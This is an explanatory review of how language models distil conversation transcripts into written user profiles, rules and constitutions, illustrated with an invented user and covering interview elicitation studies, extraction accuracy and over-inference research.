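# Distilling conversation transcripts into written user profiles, rules and constitutions

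## From conversation to written profile: the steps and the terms

A written user profile is a short text about one person that a language model writes from what the person has said, so that another model can read it in place of the conversation. Chat assistants use these profiles to fit their answers to a user, and researchers use them to simulate how a particular person would answer a survey. The idea developed in research on recommender systems, the software that picks films or products for people. These systems usually represent each user by a long list of numbers that people can't interpret. Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, proposed replacing the numbers with a paragraph of plain language, "short and clear enough for someone to review and edit directly". Under their proposal, a system first writes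 a description of limited length from the record of what the person did and liked, then makes recommendations from that description alone.

The process starts with a transcript, the word-for-word record of a person's conversation with an interviewer, a chatbot or an assistant. A profile writer, meaning a language model with instructions for this task, reads the transcript and writes the profile. The profile then goes to an assistant, which answers or acts on the person's behalf, or to a predictor, a model that guesses what the person would choose or prefer. Later the person makes her own choices, which show whether the guesses were right. These must be held-out judgements, meaning choices or ratings that the profile writer never saw. Otherwise a profile could score well just because it contained the answers.

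Research groups use different names for the parts. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) calls the profile writer an encoder and the predictor a decoder. The encoder reads some of a person's past ratings (for instance, of whether a comment is toxic) and describes the values that seem to explain them. The decoder reads that description and predicts ratings the encoder has not seen.

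Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from past conversations and write the prediction step as a formula. Let z be the profile, and let A and B be two possible answers to the same question. The predictor gives each answer a score r that depends on z, and the probability that this person prefers A is

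$$P(A \succ B \mid z) = \sigma\big(r(A \mid z) - r(B \mid z)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as A's score rises further above B's. Without z, the formula gives the same probability for everyone, so when two people want opposite answers to the same question, the model must be wrong about at least one of them. The transcript does not appear on the right-hand side, so all the predictor's information about this particular person comes through z.

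### Mara

Mara is an invented user whose messages illustrate each step. Over six weeks, she uses one assistant for her job, health, cooking and travel. Her messages include the following.

| Week | What Mara is doing | What she writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debugging code at work | "Keep it short." |
| 2 | Deciding whether to start a medicine | "Give me the full reasoning before I decide." |
| 3 | Looking for dinner recipes | "I don't eat meat." |
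| 4 | Booking a work trip | "Price first. I can live without comfort." |
| 5 | Booking a trip with her father | "Comfort matters more than price this time, my father is coming." |
| 6 | Talking about her weekend | "I cooked myself a steak on Saturday and really enjoyed it." |

A friend who knew Mara would understand most of this easily, but a profile writer would find it harder. Her wishes about length, and about price and comfort, are conditional preferences, meaning that each holds only in some circumstances. Mara never states those circumstances in general terms. She asks for one thing in week 1 and another in week 2. The steak is harder to interpret because it is not a request and seems inconsistent with week 3. The six lines leave several explanations open. She may have given up her diet, which would make "does not eat meat" a stale entry, a line that was once true of her but no longer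 is. She could also have made one exception, or have only ever meant that she avoids meat on ordinary weekdays.

### A profile, a rule and a constitution

Here are the first two weeks in three forms. A profile can be plain description:

> Mara wants short answers while she is debugging code. Before a decision about her health she wants the full reasoning.

A rule is one line of a profile that gives an instruction, with a condition where it needs one:

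> When Mara is debugging code, give the fix and leave out the explanation.

A constitution is an ordered or weighted list of rules meant to settle new cases:

> 1. If the answer bears on a decision about Mara's health, give the full reasoning.
> 2. If Mara is debugging code, give the fix without explanation.
> 3. Otherwise, answer briefly and offer to explain.

A constitution settles more cases than a descriptive profile does, partly because it goes beyond what the person said. Suppose that in week 7, halfway through a debugging session, Mara asks whether the numbness in her right hand means she should stop typing and see a doctor. The descriptive profile supports a short answer and a long one about equally well. The constitution leads to the long one because its health rule comes first. The profile writer chose that order, plausibly enough, but Mara never ranked the first two rules. There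 is even less evidence for the third rule, which covers every subject on which she has expressed no preference about length.

The term "constitution" comes from constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write principles and a model gives feedback based on them. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reverse this method. They start with a record of choices, each between two texts, and search for a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the choices as possible. The principles are plain instructions such as "select the more polite output". One of their experiments derives such lists for individual users of a public chatbot-comparison site. They call the result a "lossy", non-unique compression of the choices, meaning that some detail is lost and a different list might have done as well.

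Without an order or weights, a list of principles leaves a good part of the decision to whatever model applies it. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of reaching a decision from the same unranked list. In one, a language model read the whole list and judged for itself. In the other, each principle cast a vote and the majority won. The two procedures picked the same text 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In the case of Mara's numb hand, the assistant would have to decide for itself which rule gives way if the rules weren't numbered.

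### Why write a profile at all

Instead of using a profile, the assistant could reread Mara's whole conversation history for each new request. If they exchange 2,000 words a day, that history reaches 84,000 words in six weeks, while the descriptive profile above is two sentences long. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, cite the cost and delay of long histories as one reason for their system, in which the profile writer updates the previous summary using only the newest interactions.

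They add that models have trouble extracting preferences from a long and noisy record, and their results partly support this. One small model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 59.0 points across nine benchmarks when it read the raw histories and 75.1 when it read summaries from their trained profile writer. This gap somewhat overstates the benefit of summaries, since a version of the same model trained on raw histories reached 70.5. Shorter text always takes less compute to read, but it improves accuracy only on some tasks. On one benchmark, which asks which of two films a person preferred, even the untrained model did better with the raw history.

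A second attraction is that the person can read and correct the text. Radlinski and colleagues give the example of a made-up film viewer who liked *The Piano* and *Kill Bill* and disliked *The Hangover*. The generated summary includes the line that the viewer does not like romantic comedies. The viewer rewrites it to rule out drunken behaviour and young people's antics but welcome refined romantic comedies, and *Roman Holiday* then appears among the recommendations. The viewer could not have found or fixed the mistake in a list of numbers. Mara could correct "does not eat meat" in the same way, and only she knows what the line should become.

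However, whether a correction has any effect depends on the model that reads it. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, rebuilt a film recommender that works from written profiles. Its predictions from short profiles were nearly as accurate as those from full review histories, with an average error of 0.784 rating points against 0.763. But when they edited a profile to describe a lover of crime thrillers instead of romantic comedies, predicted ratings rose by about the same amount for romance, action and crime films, and the share of crime films in the top 50 went from 28% to 30%. The model had learned to treat a profile mostly as a sign of how generously the person rated films. Mamie and van den Bergh attribute this failure to the model's training, which rewarded predicting star ratings rather than ranking films correctly, and not to the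 use of text.

Text profiles can also move between models, because any language model can read a paragraph, while a list of numbers is usable only by the system that produced it. Nam and colleagues trained a small model to write summaries and gave these to GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, with no further training. For 308 users who were not part of the training, GPT-4o's answers with the summary beat its default answers 72% of the time. The judge was another model, trained on preferences the users had stated in a survey, so the result is evidence that the summaries gave GPT-4o usable information, but weaker evidence that the users would have been happier with the answers.

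Different models may apply the same written instruction differently. Clifford and colleagues gave different models the same principle and the same pair of texts, and asked which text the principle favoured. When both models judged that the principle applied, their answers matched in 73% of cases, against about 81% when a model was compared with itself. If Mara moves her profile to a new assistant, it may well interpret "keep it short" as a different length.

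### The price

The next model cannot use anything the profile omits. Radlinski and colleagues accept, as a condition of their design, that the recommender can only be as good as the summary it receives. Suppose the profile writer reduces Mara's travel requests to "Mara books the cheapest option". Her work trips will go well, but the assistant will put her father in a middle seat on a night flight. A more capable assistant would do no better, because the line about her father is in the transcript and not in the profile.

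A long profile can also omit the detail that matters most. Nam and colleagues tested their profile-writing model on simulated users, half of whom wanted to hear about cats and half about dogs. The trained model wrote that the user was interested in cats. Without the training, the same kind of model wrote that the user "prefers short, factual information", which doesn't help predict which animal the user wants to hear about. Retention is the share of the transcript's predictive value that the profile keeps. Sorensen and colleagues put average retention above 70% for their best profiles.

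Some systems reduce the loss of detail by keeping more than the profile. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf, 2025) describes an assistant that stores the latest dialogue in full, summaries of earlier dialogue, a searchable long-term memory and a separate profile. The profile starts as a form with empty fields for details such as interests, personality and preferred tone, which a model fills in as the conversation goes on. The component that writes the final reply consults the profile, while the other stores supply facts from earlier sessions. A detail missing from the profile may still turn up if the assistant searches for it.

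The opposite fault is a profile that claims more than the evidence supports, and the profile writer's instructions affect how likely this is. In *PRISM-X* (2026), GPT-4o turns a user's survey answers and conversation history into a "user portrait" and is told to infer unstated or hidden preferences. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) builds each profile from 50 of the user's exchanges under six fixed headings, the last of which is for anything that lacks evidence or conflicts across the samples. Mara's steak belongs under a heading like that, but a writer told to find hidden preferences might instead record that she has a hidden love of meat.

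A profile writer cannot recover what the person never said, however good the writer or the instructions. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas, and a predictor tried to guess their answers from the interview. When it guessed wrong from the complete transcript, a second model searched that transcript for any passage that distinguished the person's actual choice from the alternatives. In 85% of these cases, it found none.

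### The two tests

There is no correct profile of Mara to compare hers with. *RLPF* (2024), which trains a model to write user summaries, likewise notes that a record of someone's activity does not come with a true summary. So the profile has to be tested with evidence from Mara herself, which she can give in two ways. The test of prediction is whether a model that reads the profile correctly guesses her held-out judgements. The test of endorsement is whether Mara, after reading the profile, says that it describes her or that she wants it followed.

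## Holding a conversation that contains the preferences

A profile writer cannot recover what Mara never said, so the kind of conversation matters. Her six messages come from an ordinary chat log, which has the advantage of recording real requests. When Mara wrote that comfort mattered more than price, she had a trip to book, and she gave her reason. But the log covers only what she needed in those six weeks. She has not travelled with a friend or made a medical decision in a hurry, and the assistant had no reason to ask about either.

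The alternative is to interview her. An interviewer can ask everyone the same questions or adapt each question to the previous answer, and a language model can do either cheaply. Good human interviewers adapt their questions, but whether this improves a model's predictions seems to depend on what the model has to predict.

### Five minutes of questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, let GPT-4 ask the questions. They call the method generative active task elicitation, or GATE, and a revised version of the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They treat an interview as a trade between the person's effort and the accuracy of the predictor that reads the result. If s is the transcript, the best way of asking is the one that makes this quantity smallest, on average over people:

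$$\alpha\, C(s) + \beta\, D(f, \hat f_s)$$

Here C(s) is the burden the transcript s puts on the person, for instance the time it takes. f is the person's own judgements, $\hat f_s$ is the predictor's guesses after reading s, and D is the average gap between them. The weights α and β set how much of the person's time a gain in accuracy is worth. In the experiments everyone had up to five minutes, so the time spent was roughly constant and accuracy could be compared.

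The 388 participants each worked on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. GPT-4 asked some of them open-ended questions and others yes-or-no questions. It gave a third group invented cases to judge, such as stealing from a large corporation that wouldn't notice the loss. Other participants only wrote a paragraph about their preferences. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgements from the transcript or the paragraph. Its score was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer.

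For articles, the questions led to significantly better predictions than having people label ready-made examples. The result for the loaf of bread was weaker. Five minutes of questions improved predictions compared with having no information about the person. But with about 30 people per method, Li and colleagues could not establish that the questions worked better than the paragraph people wrote unaided. Yes-or-no questions scored higher than the paragraph, but the difference was too uncertain to show a real advantage.

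Another difficulty is that people state rules based on the cases that come to mind, and may realize they meant something else when they see a new case. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then a few minutes later accepted one ending in ".edu". Mara's "I don't eat meat" may be the same kind of rule.

### An hour of questions

Stealing bread is a narrow subject, and GPT-4 could ask about it directly, but a personal assistant needs a profile that covers decisions nobody listed in advance. Su and colleagues came closer to that situation with a study in which a model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. The model had to ask one question on each of ten fixed psychological themes, including trade-offs, fears, blind spots, coping with stress and the person's life story. It worded the questions differently for each participant to draw out concrete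 stories. After reading the answers, it asked three to five follow-up questions about anything unclear, inconsistent or emotionally charged, quoting the person's own words where it could. Then it wrote a summary of the person.

The 25 dilemmas that followed described everyday situations in which values or obligations conflicted and there was no correct answer. One asked how to respond to a friend who repeatedly cancels plans. Seventeen were multiple-choice questions, seven asked for a rating on a five-point scale, and one asked for a ranking of five options.

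GPT-5 predicted each participant's answers from different parts of the interview. Su and colleagues compared these predictions with two baselines. In the first, GPT-5 answered as an ordinary respondent, with no information about any participant. The second, the majority baseline, guesses the answer that most of the other participants gave to each question.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
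| The ten core questions and answers | 0.395 |
| The full transcript, with adaptive follow-ups | 0.400 |
| The interviewer's summary | 0.388 |
| No information about the person | 0.392 |
| Majority baseline | 0.407 |

Giving the predictor the full transcript of an hour of conversation improved its score by less than one percentage point over giving it no information, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.4 to +4.1 points. A second predictor, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4 Pro, scored 0.357 with the full transcript and 0.372 with no information. The summary, which is the input most like a profile, did about as well as the transcript, but that means little because neither helped.

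### Adaptive against fixed questions

Su and colleagues could check whether the interviewer had asked poor follow-up questions, because 26 of the participants also answered the same four fixed questions. One was about an occasion when money, time or other people's expectations had forced a compromise on something the person cared about, and another was about a principle the person usually follows and a time they broke it. Accuracy was 0.402 with the adaptive follow-ups and 0.394 with the fixed ones, a difference well within chance. The comparison isn't quite even, because the fixed answers were somewhat shorter and came after the dilemmas, which could have influenced them.

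*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with different people in each group. A model interviewed 139 homeowners about replacing windows and doors, choosing its own follow-up questions. Another 154 answered fixed questions on the same topics, with no follow-ups. Both interviews took around 30 minutes. A predictor then read each person's interview, along with demographic details and a few personality scales, and predicted how that person would react to real advertising. The participants had rated two mailers and two commercials and ranked two sets of three marketing claims.

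The adaptive interviews yielded more material. People said 952 words on average, compared with 609 in the other interviews, and covered 7.3 of nine possible themes, compared with 5.9, when describing how they had come to buy. Although fewer people took part in the adaptive interviews, they revealed 238 distinct customer needs, compared with 188. The adaptive version is the better choice for a company that wants to know what its customers need.

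The predictions, however, were about equally accurate after adaptive and fixed interviews. Rating accuracy, where 1 means every predicted rating was exact, was 0.743 after adaptive interviews and 0.742 after fixed ones. Ranking agreement, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, was 0.345 and 0.344 respectively. Demographic details alone gave a rating accuracy of about 0.73, so neither kind of interview added much.

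The two experiments have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement more convincing. The fixed interviews in the study by Deng and colleagues included no follow-ups, which should have favoured the adaptive side. Su and colleagues gave the same people a similar number of follow-ups of each kind. The results don't rule out a small benefit from adaptive questions. Neither study asked participants whether a profile written from the interview described them, and adaptive questions might help more on that measure.

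### What the transcripts lacked

When a predictor gets a person wrong after reading an hour-long interview, it may have missed relevant information, in which case a better model would help. The interview may also have lacked that information, and then a better interview would help. To tell these cases apart, Su and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the transcripts twice and required it to support every claim about a transcript with a word-for-word quotation.

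The first audit, which found nothing to separate the options in 85% of the errors, covered all 453 wrong predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas. The auditing model was given the transcript, the person's answer and GPT-5's prediction. A passage counted only if it would noticeably change how likely a careful reader thought each option was. When the model found such a passage, it checked whether GPT-5 had cited it and, if so, where GPT-5's reasoning went wrong.

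Even when nothing in the transcript distinguished between the options, it more often than not contained something related, typically a general disposition that was relevant to the dilemma but didn't settle it. GPT-5 overlooked usable evidence in 4% of the errors, failed to combine evidence from several answers in another 4%, and drew the wrong conclusion from the right passage in 7%. In that last group, it tended to choose better-behaved responses than the participants had. For example, in the dilemma about the friend who keeps cancelling, it chose to talk things through, while participants had withdrawn or set a limit.

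In the first audit, the auditor was shown the answers and found relevant evidence behind 63% of a sample of correct predictions, against 15% of the wrong ones. An auditor that sees the answer can find evidence for it in hindsight, so the second audit hid both the answers and the predictions. For each of 782 person-dilemma pairs, the model judged from the transcript alone whether anything bore on the choice and, if so, which option it favoured.

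This blind audit found evidence in 52% of the pairings. The two audits used different standards, which helps explain why this figure seems to conflict with the 85%. The first audit excluded any passage that supported the wrong prediction as strongly as the right answer, and a blind auditor can't apply that rule. Most of the evidence was also weak. The person had said something explicit about the kind of situation in the dilemma in only nine pairings.

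Worse, the evidence was often misleading. Where the blind auditor found evidence in what a person had said about herself, the option it favoured was her actual choice 35% of the time. Choosing the majority answer would have been more accurate, since it was right in 48% of the same pairings.

No human checked these audits. A second model, from the GPT-6 family and the same company as the predictor, repeated them. It agreed with 91% of the labels in the first audit and 81% of the blind judgements about whether evidence existed. The sample is also small and mostly young. Su and colleagues recruited 46 participants through campus networks and online media, and 36 of them were in their twenties.

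### Traits and decisions

The interviews did contain some information about the participants. GPT-5 also guessed each person's Myers-Briggs type (MBTI), one of 16 personality categories. It made two guesses per person, and Su and colleagues counted a success if either matched a type the person had reported. GPT-5 succeeded for 15 people (a rate of 0.326) when it read only the ten core answers, and for 25 (0.543) when it also read the adaptive follow-ups. The same follow-ups raised its accuracy on the dilemmas by half a percentage point.

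Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews elicit traits rather than "decision policies". A trait is a general disposition, such as being careful with money. A decision policy determines what the person does when two dispositions conflict. An interviewer could easily learn that Mara is thrifty and devoted to her father, but the assistant still wouldn't know which flight to book for the two of them or how much extra to spend.

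The personality result supports this conclusion less strongly than the audits do. Myers-Briggs types are coarse, and some participants reported two. The follow-ups improved the match by only about one point on the Big Five, which personality researchers generally prefer.

A less hopeful reading is that many of the participants had no settled policy to elicit. Five pairs of dilemmas posed the same trade-off in two versions, for example between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Participants took the same side both times in only 33% of the pairs. Some may have had good reasons for treating the versions differently. But if Mara would decide a dilemma one way on Monday and the other way on Thursday, no interview can reveal what she "really" prefers. Su and colleagues don't report retest agreement, which is how often people repeat their answers when asked again, so it is unclear how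 well even a perfect interviewer could have done.

Collecting more conversation does not seem to help. Among the 46 participants, longer transcripts were not associated with more accurate predictions. One participant, who co-wrote the paper, asked an assistant that remembered months of their chats to predict the same 25 answers. The assistant scored 0.388, while GPT-5 scored 0.628 using this person's interview and 0.500 with no information. This result comes from only one person, and the assistant had already seen the study's materials.

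Recorded interviews with public figures offer a better test of quantity. In *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) collected an average of 11.5 hours of interviews for each of 1,000 people. For 100 of them, they had a model predict what the person said in later interviews. For each new question, they gave the model either the 100 most relevant past answers or 1,000 past answers in order of date. Two of the three judge models rated the predictions from the 100 relevant answers closer in content to the real ones, and the third rated both sets of predictions almost the same. But the 1,000 answers led to fewer contradictions of known facts. The study tested only predictions of what people say in interviews, which is easier to find in old interviews than what they would choose.

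### Asking about past choices

Deng and colleagues also tried giving the predictor data closer to its task. To predict a person's ratings of one mailer, they gave it that person's ratings of the other mailer, along with their comments, and they did the same with the commercials. Accuracy rose from 0.743 to 0.787. The whole interview, including the personality scales, had raised it only from 0.731 to 0.743.

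This may overstate the method's benefit. One set of ratings shows how readily a person gives high marks, and that alone would improve the next prediction. Knowing this doesn't help predict how the person would rank three claims, and there the gain, from 0.348 to 0.370, could be chance. An assistant choosing between two flights has a task more like the ranking.

Still, it makes sense to ask about decisions that resemble the ones the profile will serve. Su and colleagues propose short questions about what the person actually did when a stated constraint forced a trade-off, spread over all the areas in which the model will later decide. For Mara, that means starting from the assistant's work. It will have to choose how much to explain, what to book and which recipes to suggest. In each area, the interviewer looks for a point where two of her wishes could conflict and the transcript leaves the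 winner open, and then asks about the last time it happened. The first question could concern travel:

> When did you last travel with someone other than your father and find that the comfortable option cost more than you had planned to spend? What did you book?

This would settle whether her request in week 5 was about her father or about having company. If she paid for comfort when she travelled with a friend, "my father is coming" is too narrow a condition for the profile. If she took the cheap seats, that condition is probably about right.

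> When did you last have to decide something about your health with only a few minutes to spare? What did you read first, and what did you skip?

Her answer would show whether she still wants the full reasoning when she is short of time. That would help settle the case of the numb hand.

> Think of the evenings in the past month when meat was the easiest thing to cook. On which of them did you eat it?

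How to interpret the steak depends on how often she ate meat on those evenings. If she did on most of them, the entry "does not eat meat" is out of date. Eating meat on a single Saturday would suggest an exception, while eating it on several weekends in a row would suggest that she keeps the diet only on working days.

All three ask what she did before asking why, because people often construct their reasons afterwards. One past choice doesn't establish a rule, so the interviewer should follow up by changing one circumstance, for example by asking whether she would have booked the same seats if her employer had been paying. Adaptive questions may be more useful here than for drawing out someone's life story. Mara may also have no relevant occasion to report. Six of the 26 people who answered the fixed questions had no usable answer to one of them. The interviewer can then invent a case, as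 GPT-4 did with the stolen bread, but the transcript should mark her answer as hypothetical.

A person has to design these questions, or at least instruct a model to ask them. The essay *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys* argues that a model simply told to interview someone may imitate a stereotypical psychoanalyst. Questions about fears, blind spots and life stories do somewhat resemble a psychoanalyst's. The essay proposes training the interviewer on a large collection of survey answers, each labelled with an anonymous respondent number. At every step, a search picks the question whose answer most raises the probability the model assigns to the correct respondent, and the interviewer is trained on the resulting sequences. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang et al., 2025) describes a related system for opinion polls and student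 assessment, which simulates possible answers to find questions that reduce its uncertainty.

Such methods depend on choosing the right uncertainty to reduce. For an assistant, a good question has possible answers that would lead to different actions. A question about an unusual hobby could distinguish Mara from everyone else and still be useless for booking her flights.

The benefit of asking about past choices under a constraint is still untested, and the nearest evidence is discouraging. Su and colleagues took a step in this direction with their four fixed questions. GPT-5 cited answers to these questions in 59% of its multiple-choice predictions, compared with 38% for the same people's answers to adaptive follow-ups, but it was no more accurate as a result. Su and colleagues respond that the questions must be even closer to the decisions being predicted. They may be right, but unless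 someone defines "close enough" in advance, any failure could be blamed on questions that weren't close enough. As a fair test, they suggest asking the same people both kinds of question, specifying the comparison beforehand, and checking whether the predictions beat the majority baseline.

If the interview questions are very close to the test questions, the person may simply be giving the answers early. In a Stanford study of 1,052 people, two-hour interviews helped a model predict survey answers, but Deng and colleagues point out that the interviews covered many of the same subjects as the surveys. This overlap doesn't matter to Mara, who only wants the right flight. But a researcher who wants to know whether the interview revealed how she decides would have to test her on trips the interview didn't cover.

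## Writing the profile from the transcript

Many profile writers are ordinary language models given the transcript and a prompt, which is a page or so of written instructions. Several recent papers print their prompts in full, and these prompts differ on which statements count, how much support a line of the profile needs, and what the model should do when it doesn't know.

### Choosing the statements

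The profile writer first has to find what the person said about herself. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) builds health profiles of chatbot users from their messages alone. A model picks out details that could matter for physical or mental health, including diet, family conditions and finances, and gives each one a label from a fixed list.

Leaving out the assistant's replies keeps the model from recording the assistant's mistakes as facts about the user. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu et al., 2025), a test of the memory systems behind chat assistants, gives the example of an assistant that misremembers a user's friends as Linda and Mark. The user answers that they are Linda and Joseph, but the memory system stores Mark. However, short answers often make no sense without the question. If the assistant offers Mara an aisle seat or a window seat and she writes "the second one", a model that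 sees only her messages can't record her preference. It is probably safer to show the model both sides of the conversation and accept only the user's messages as evidence.

The profile writer can also misread the user's own words. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a user reconsiders an earlier dislike because of a new fascination with parrots, but the system records that the user dislikes parrots. Some statements aren't about the user. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a middle-aged professional who once role-played as a student with a chatbot. The student's details shouldn't appear in a CV that the assistant later drafts for that person.

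### Lasting preferences and passing requests

Much of what people type to an assistant concerns only the current task. *HERO* (2026) prompts a model to distinguish one-time events (a visit to Tokyo), temporary states (an injury) and stable traits (a taste for spicy food). The model writes each item as a sentence that makes sense without the conversation, so "liked it" becomes "liked the sci-fi movie *Dune*".

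A short transcript often doesn't contain enough to sort items this way. When Mara wrote "Price first", she may have meant that trip or every work trip. Some researchers therefore prompt the model to look for repetition. The profiles in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026), which are meant to help a model persuade people, include only what the person stated clearly or implied consistently across several passages. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* also has a model write a guide to what satisfies each user, count the sessions that support each rule, and give less weight to evidence from a single session.

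Repetition is a good test for habits of speech, which show up in message after message, but a poor one for facts, since someone may mention an allergy only once. Each of Mara's wishes appears once in six weeks, so a rule that kept only repeated items would leave her profile empty.

### Quotations as support

A quotation beside each line lets Mara or anyone else check where the line came from. Xiao and colleagues require each entry in their format to include the exact statement from the dialogue, along with an identifier, a type (explicit or implicit), a label and a confidence level.

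Other prompts forbid quotations, usually because of what the profile is for. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* uses its profiles to make a model imitate a user, and bans quotations and anything else the model could treat as a sample reply. *MIRROR* (2026), which is about writing in a person's style, requires a "specific and evidence-based" report but no whole sentences from the person's past texts. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026), the profile writer is not allowed to cite evidence at all. These choices may suit the model that reads the profile, but a human reader can't tell a well-supported line from a guess. One solution is to keep a second copy with the quotations.

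A quotation can be real and still not support the profile line it is cited for. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace an AI agent's claims to their sources, distinguishes the sources an agent cites from those that actually support its claims. *GraphProfiler* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model read the cited texts and decide whether they support a claim about the user fully, partly or not at all. "Partly" means that they support only a broader or weaker version of the claim. The model also records whether the user disclosed the information directly or left only clues.

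Mara's "I don't eat meat" fully supports the line "Mara said she doesn't eat meat". It only partly supports "Mara is a vegetarian", because she might eat fish, and it doesn't support "Mara objects to killing animals". A profile could still print the same quotation beside all three. Checking each line against only its cited message would miss the steak in week 6, so the profile writer has to search the rest of the transcript for evidence against each line, as the satisfaction guide in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* requires.

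### Duplicates and doubts

Over a year of chats, Mara might ask for short answers dozens of times in different words. Merging these requests keeps the profile short, but the merged line should record how many times she asked and when, since a request she made forty times deserves more trust than one she made once. Two lines are duplicates only if they apply in the same circumstances. "Price first" and "comfort matters more than price" are about the same subject, but merging them into "Mara balances price and comfort" would lose both preferences.

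Rewriting can also remove signs of doubt. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, on ten invented cases in which someone mentioned in passing that a colleague, Alice, had been promoted to administrator. Both products stored the promotion as an established fact every time, while a system that kept the original words never did.

The wording affected what other models did with the note. Kwon had five models decide on requests for access to a system. They approved 81% of the requests when the note stated flatly that Alice was an administrator, but between 0% and 40%, depending on the model, when it read "probably". Attributing the claim to a user made a clear difference for only one model. In a related test, adding the label "unverified" had no effect on two of the five models. One researcher constructed these cases, but his advice to keep the tentative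 wording takes almost no effort to follow. If Mara writes that she might be allergic to penicillin, the profile should keep "might".

### Portrait, list or fields

Published profiles come in three main forms. One is a prose portrait of the person. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* uses a portrait of 500 to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), written as "You are..." for a model that will play the person. Its prompt tells the model writing the profile to write less when it has little information and to say so when a person is unremarkable, which reduces the pressure to embellish. Prose can explain how two facts are connected, such as that Mara pays for comfort because of her father. However, every sentence tends to sound equally certain, and a wrong detail is hard to remove without rewriting the sentences around it.

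*Pay What LLM Wants* (2025) gives a model the same 65 survey answers either as a list of questions and answers or as a life story written by GPT-4o. The list contains only what the person answered. To write the story, GPT-4o needs transitions and probably motives, which the survey may not supply.

A short list of points, as in *HERO*, is easier to check. Mara can delete one line without touching the others, and each line can have its own date and quotation. But a line may be misleading on its own, as "Mara puts price first" is without the line about her father.

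Fixed fields make profiles easy to compare and show where information is missing, but they can also lead the model to fill gaps with guesses. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) gives its profile-writing model statistics about a person's browsing and language, which can't fill every field. When something is missing, the model must choose "one single plausible value and stick to it firmly". That may be harmless when the aim is a consistent character for a simulated debate, but in a real user's profile the same instruction produces inventions that look exactly like facts.

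*Beyond Borrowed Histories* measured how much a fixed-field profile helps a model imitate someone. For each of five users, a judge model compared the user's real next message with an imitation and had to pick the real one. It chose the imitation 18% of the time when the imitating model had no profile and 24% when it had one. A perfect imitation would score about 50%. For one of the five users, the profile made the imitation less convincing. Separate models trained on each user's messages reached 56%. The comparison is rough because they started from a different base model, but one-sentence profile fields evidently leave out much of how a person writes.

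*PersonaVLM* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much each part of a combined system contributes. The system has separate stores for basic attributes, facts and habits, plus an episodic memory that holds summaries of past events and the dialogue turns themselves. Removing the episodic memory lowered accuracy by 12.4 percentage points on shorter histories and 5.2 on longer ones. Removing any other store lowered it by less than two points. The test included questions about details of past conversations, which favours the episodic memory because it contains them. Still, the result is a good reason to keep the transcript after writing the profile.

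### How much models find

Xiao and colleagues tested extraction on 2,500 real dialogues of 6 to 249 turns from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They kept only users who had revealed something about themselves implicitly, which probably makes the task harder than usual. DeepSeek-v3.2 drafted the reference entries, two human annotators checked them, and a further round settled disagreements. Each tested model then extracted its own entries from the same dialogues.

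Precision is the share of the model's entries that match a reference entry, and recall is the share of reference entries that the model found. The F1 score combines them and is high only when both are high. DeepSeek-v3.2 had the best F1 score, 0.674, just ahead of GPT-5.2 with 0.672, while Llama 4 Maverick scored only 0.377.

Models with similar F1 scores made different mistakes. Qwen3-max had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.62. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found more, with a recall of 0.84, but a larger share of its entries were wrong. Which fault is worse depends partly on who reads the profile. Mara can delete a false line when she sees it, but she may not notice that something is missing. If she never looks at the profile, the false line stays and the assistant acts on it.

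All the models found information the user had stated directly more easily than information the user had only implied. In a separate breakdown, DeepSeek-v3.2 found 54% of the stated entries and 47% of the implied ones, while GPT-4.1-mini found 55% and 0.3%. Memory systems that used GPT-4.1-mini generally found more than the model did alone, but often by storing far too much. EverMemOS, for example, had a recall of 0.93 but a precision of 0.05, so only about one in twenty of its entries matched the reference.

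These scores are better than they look, because even careful people disagree about what belongs in a profile: the two annotators' sets of entries agreed with an F1 of only 0.763. DeepSeek-v3.2's first place is doubtful, since the same model drafted the reference entries and judged whether the answers matched them. Its judgements on this task agreed with the human experts' in 73% of cases. The tested models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

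### How much models invent

A wrong entry may be a misreading or a detail that doesn't belong in a profile. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) study what they call over-inference, claims about a user that go beyond the evidence. They assembled 150 fictional people with 15 attributes each and gave the models three facts about each person. One of these people is a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over the coffee.

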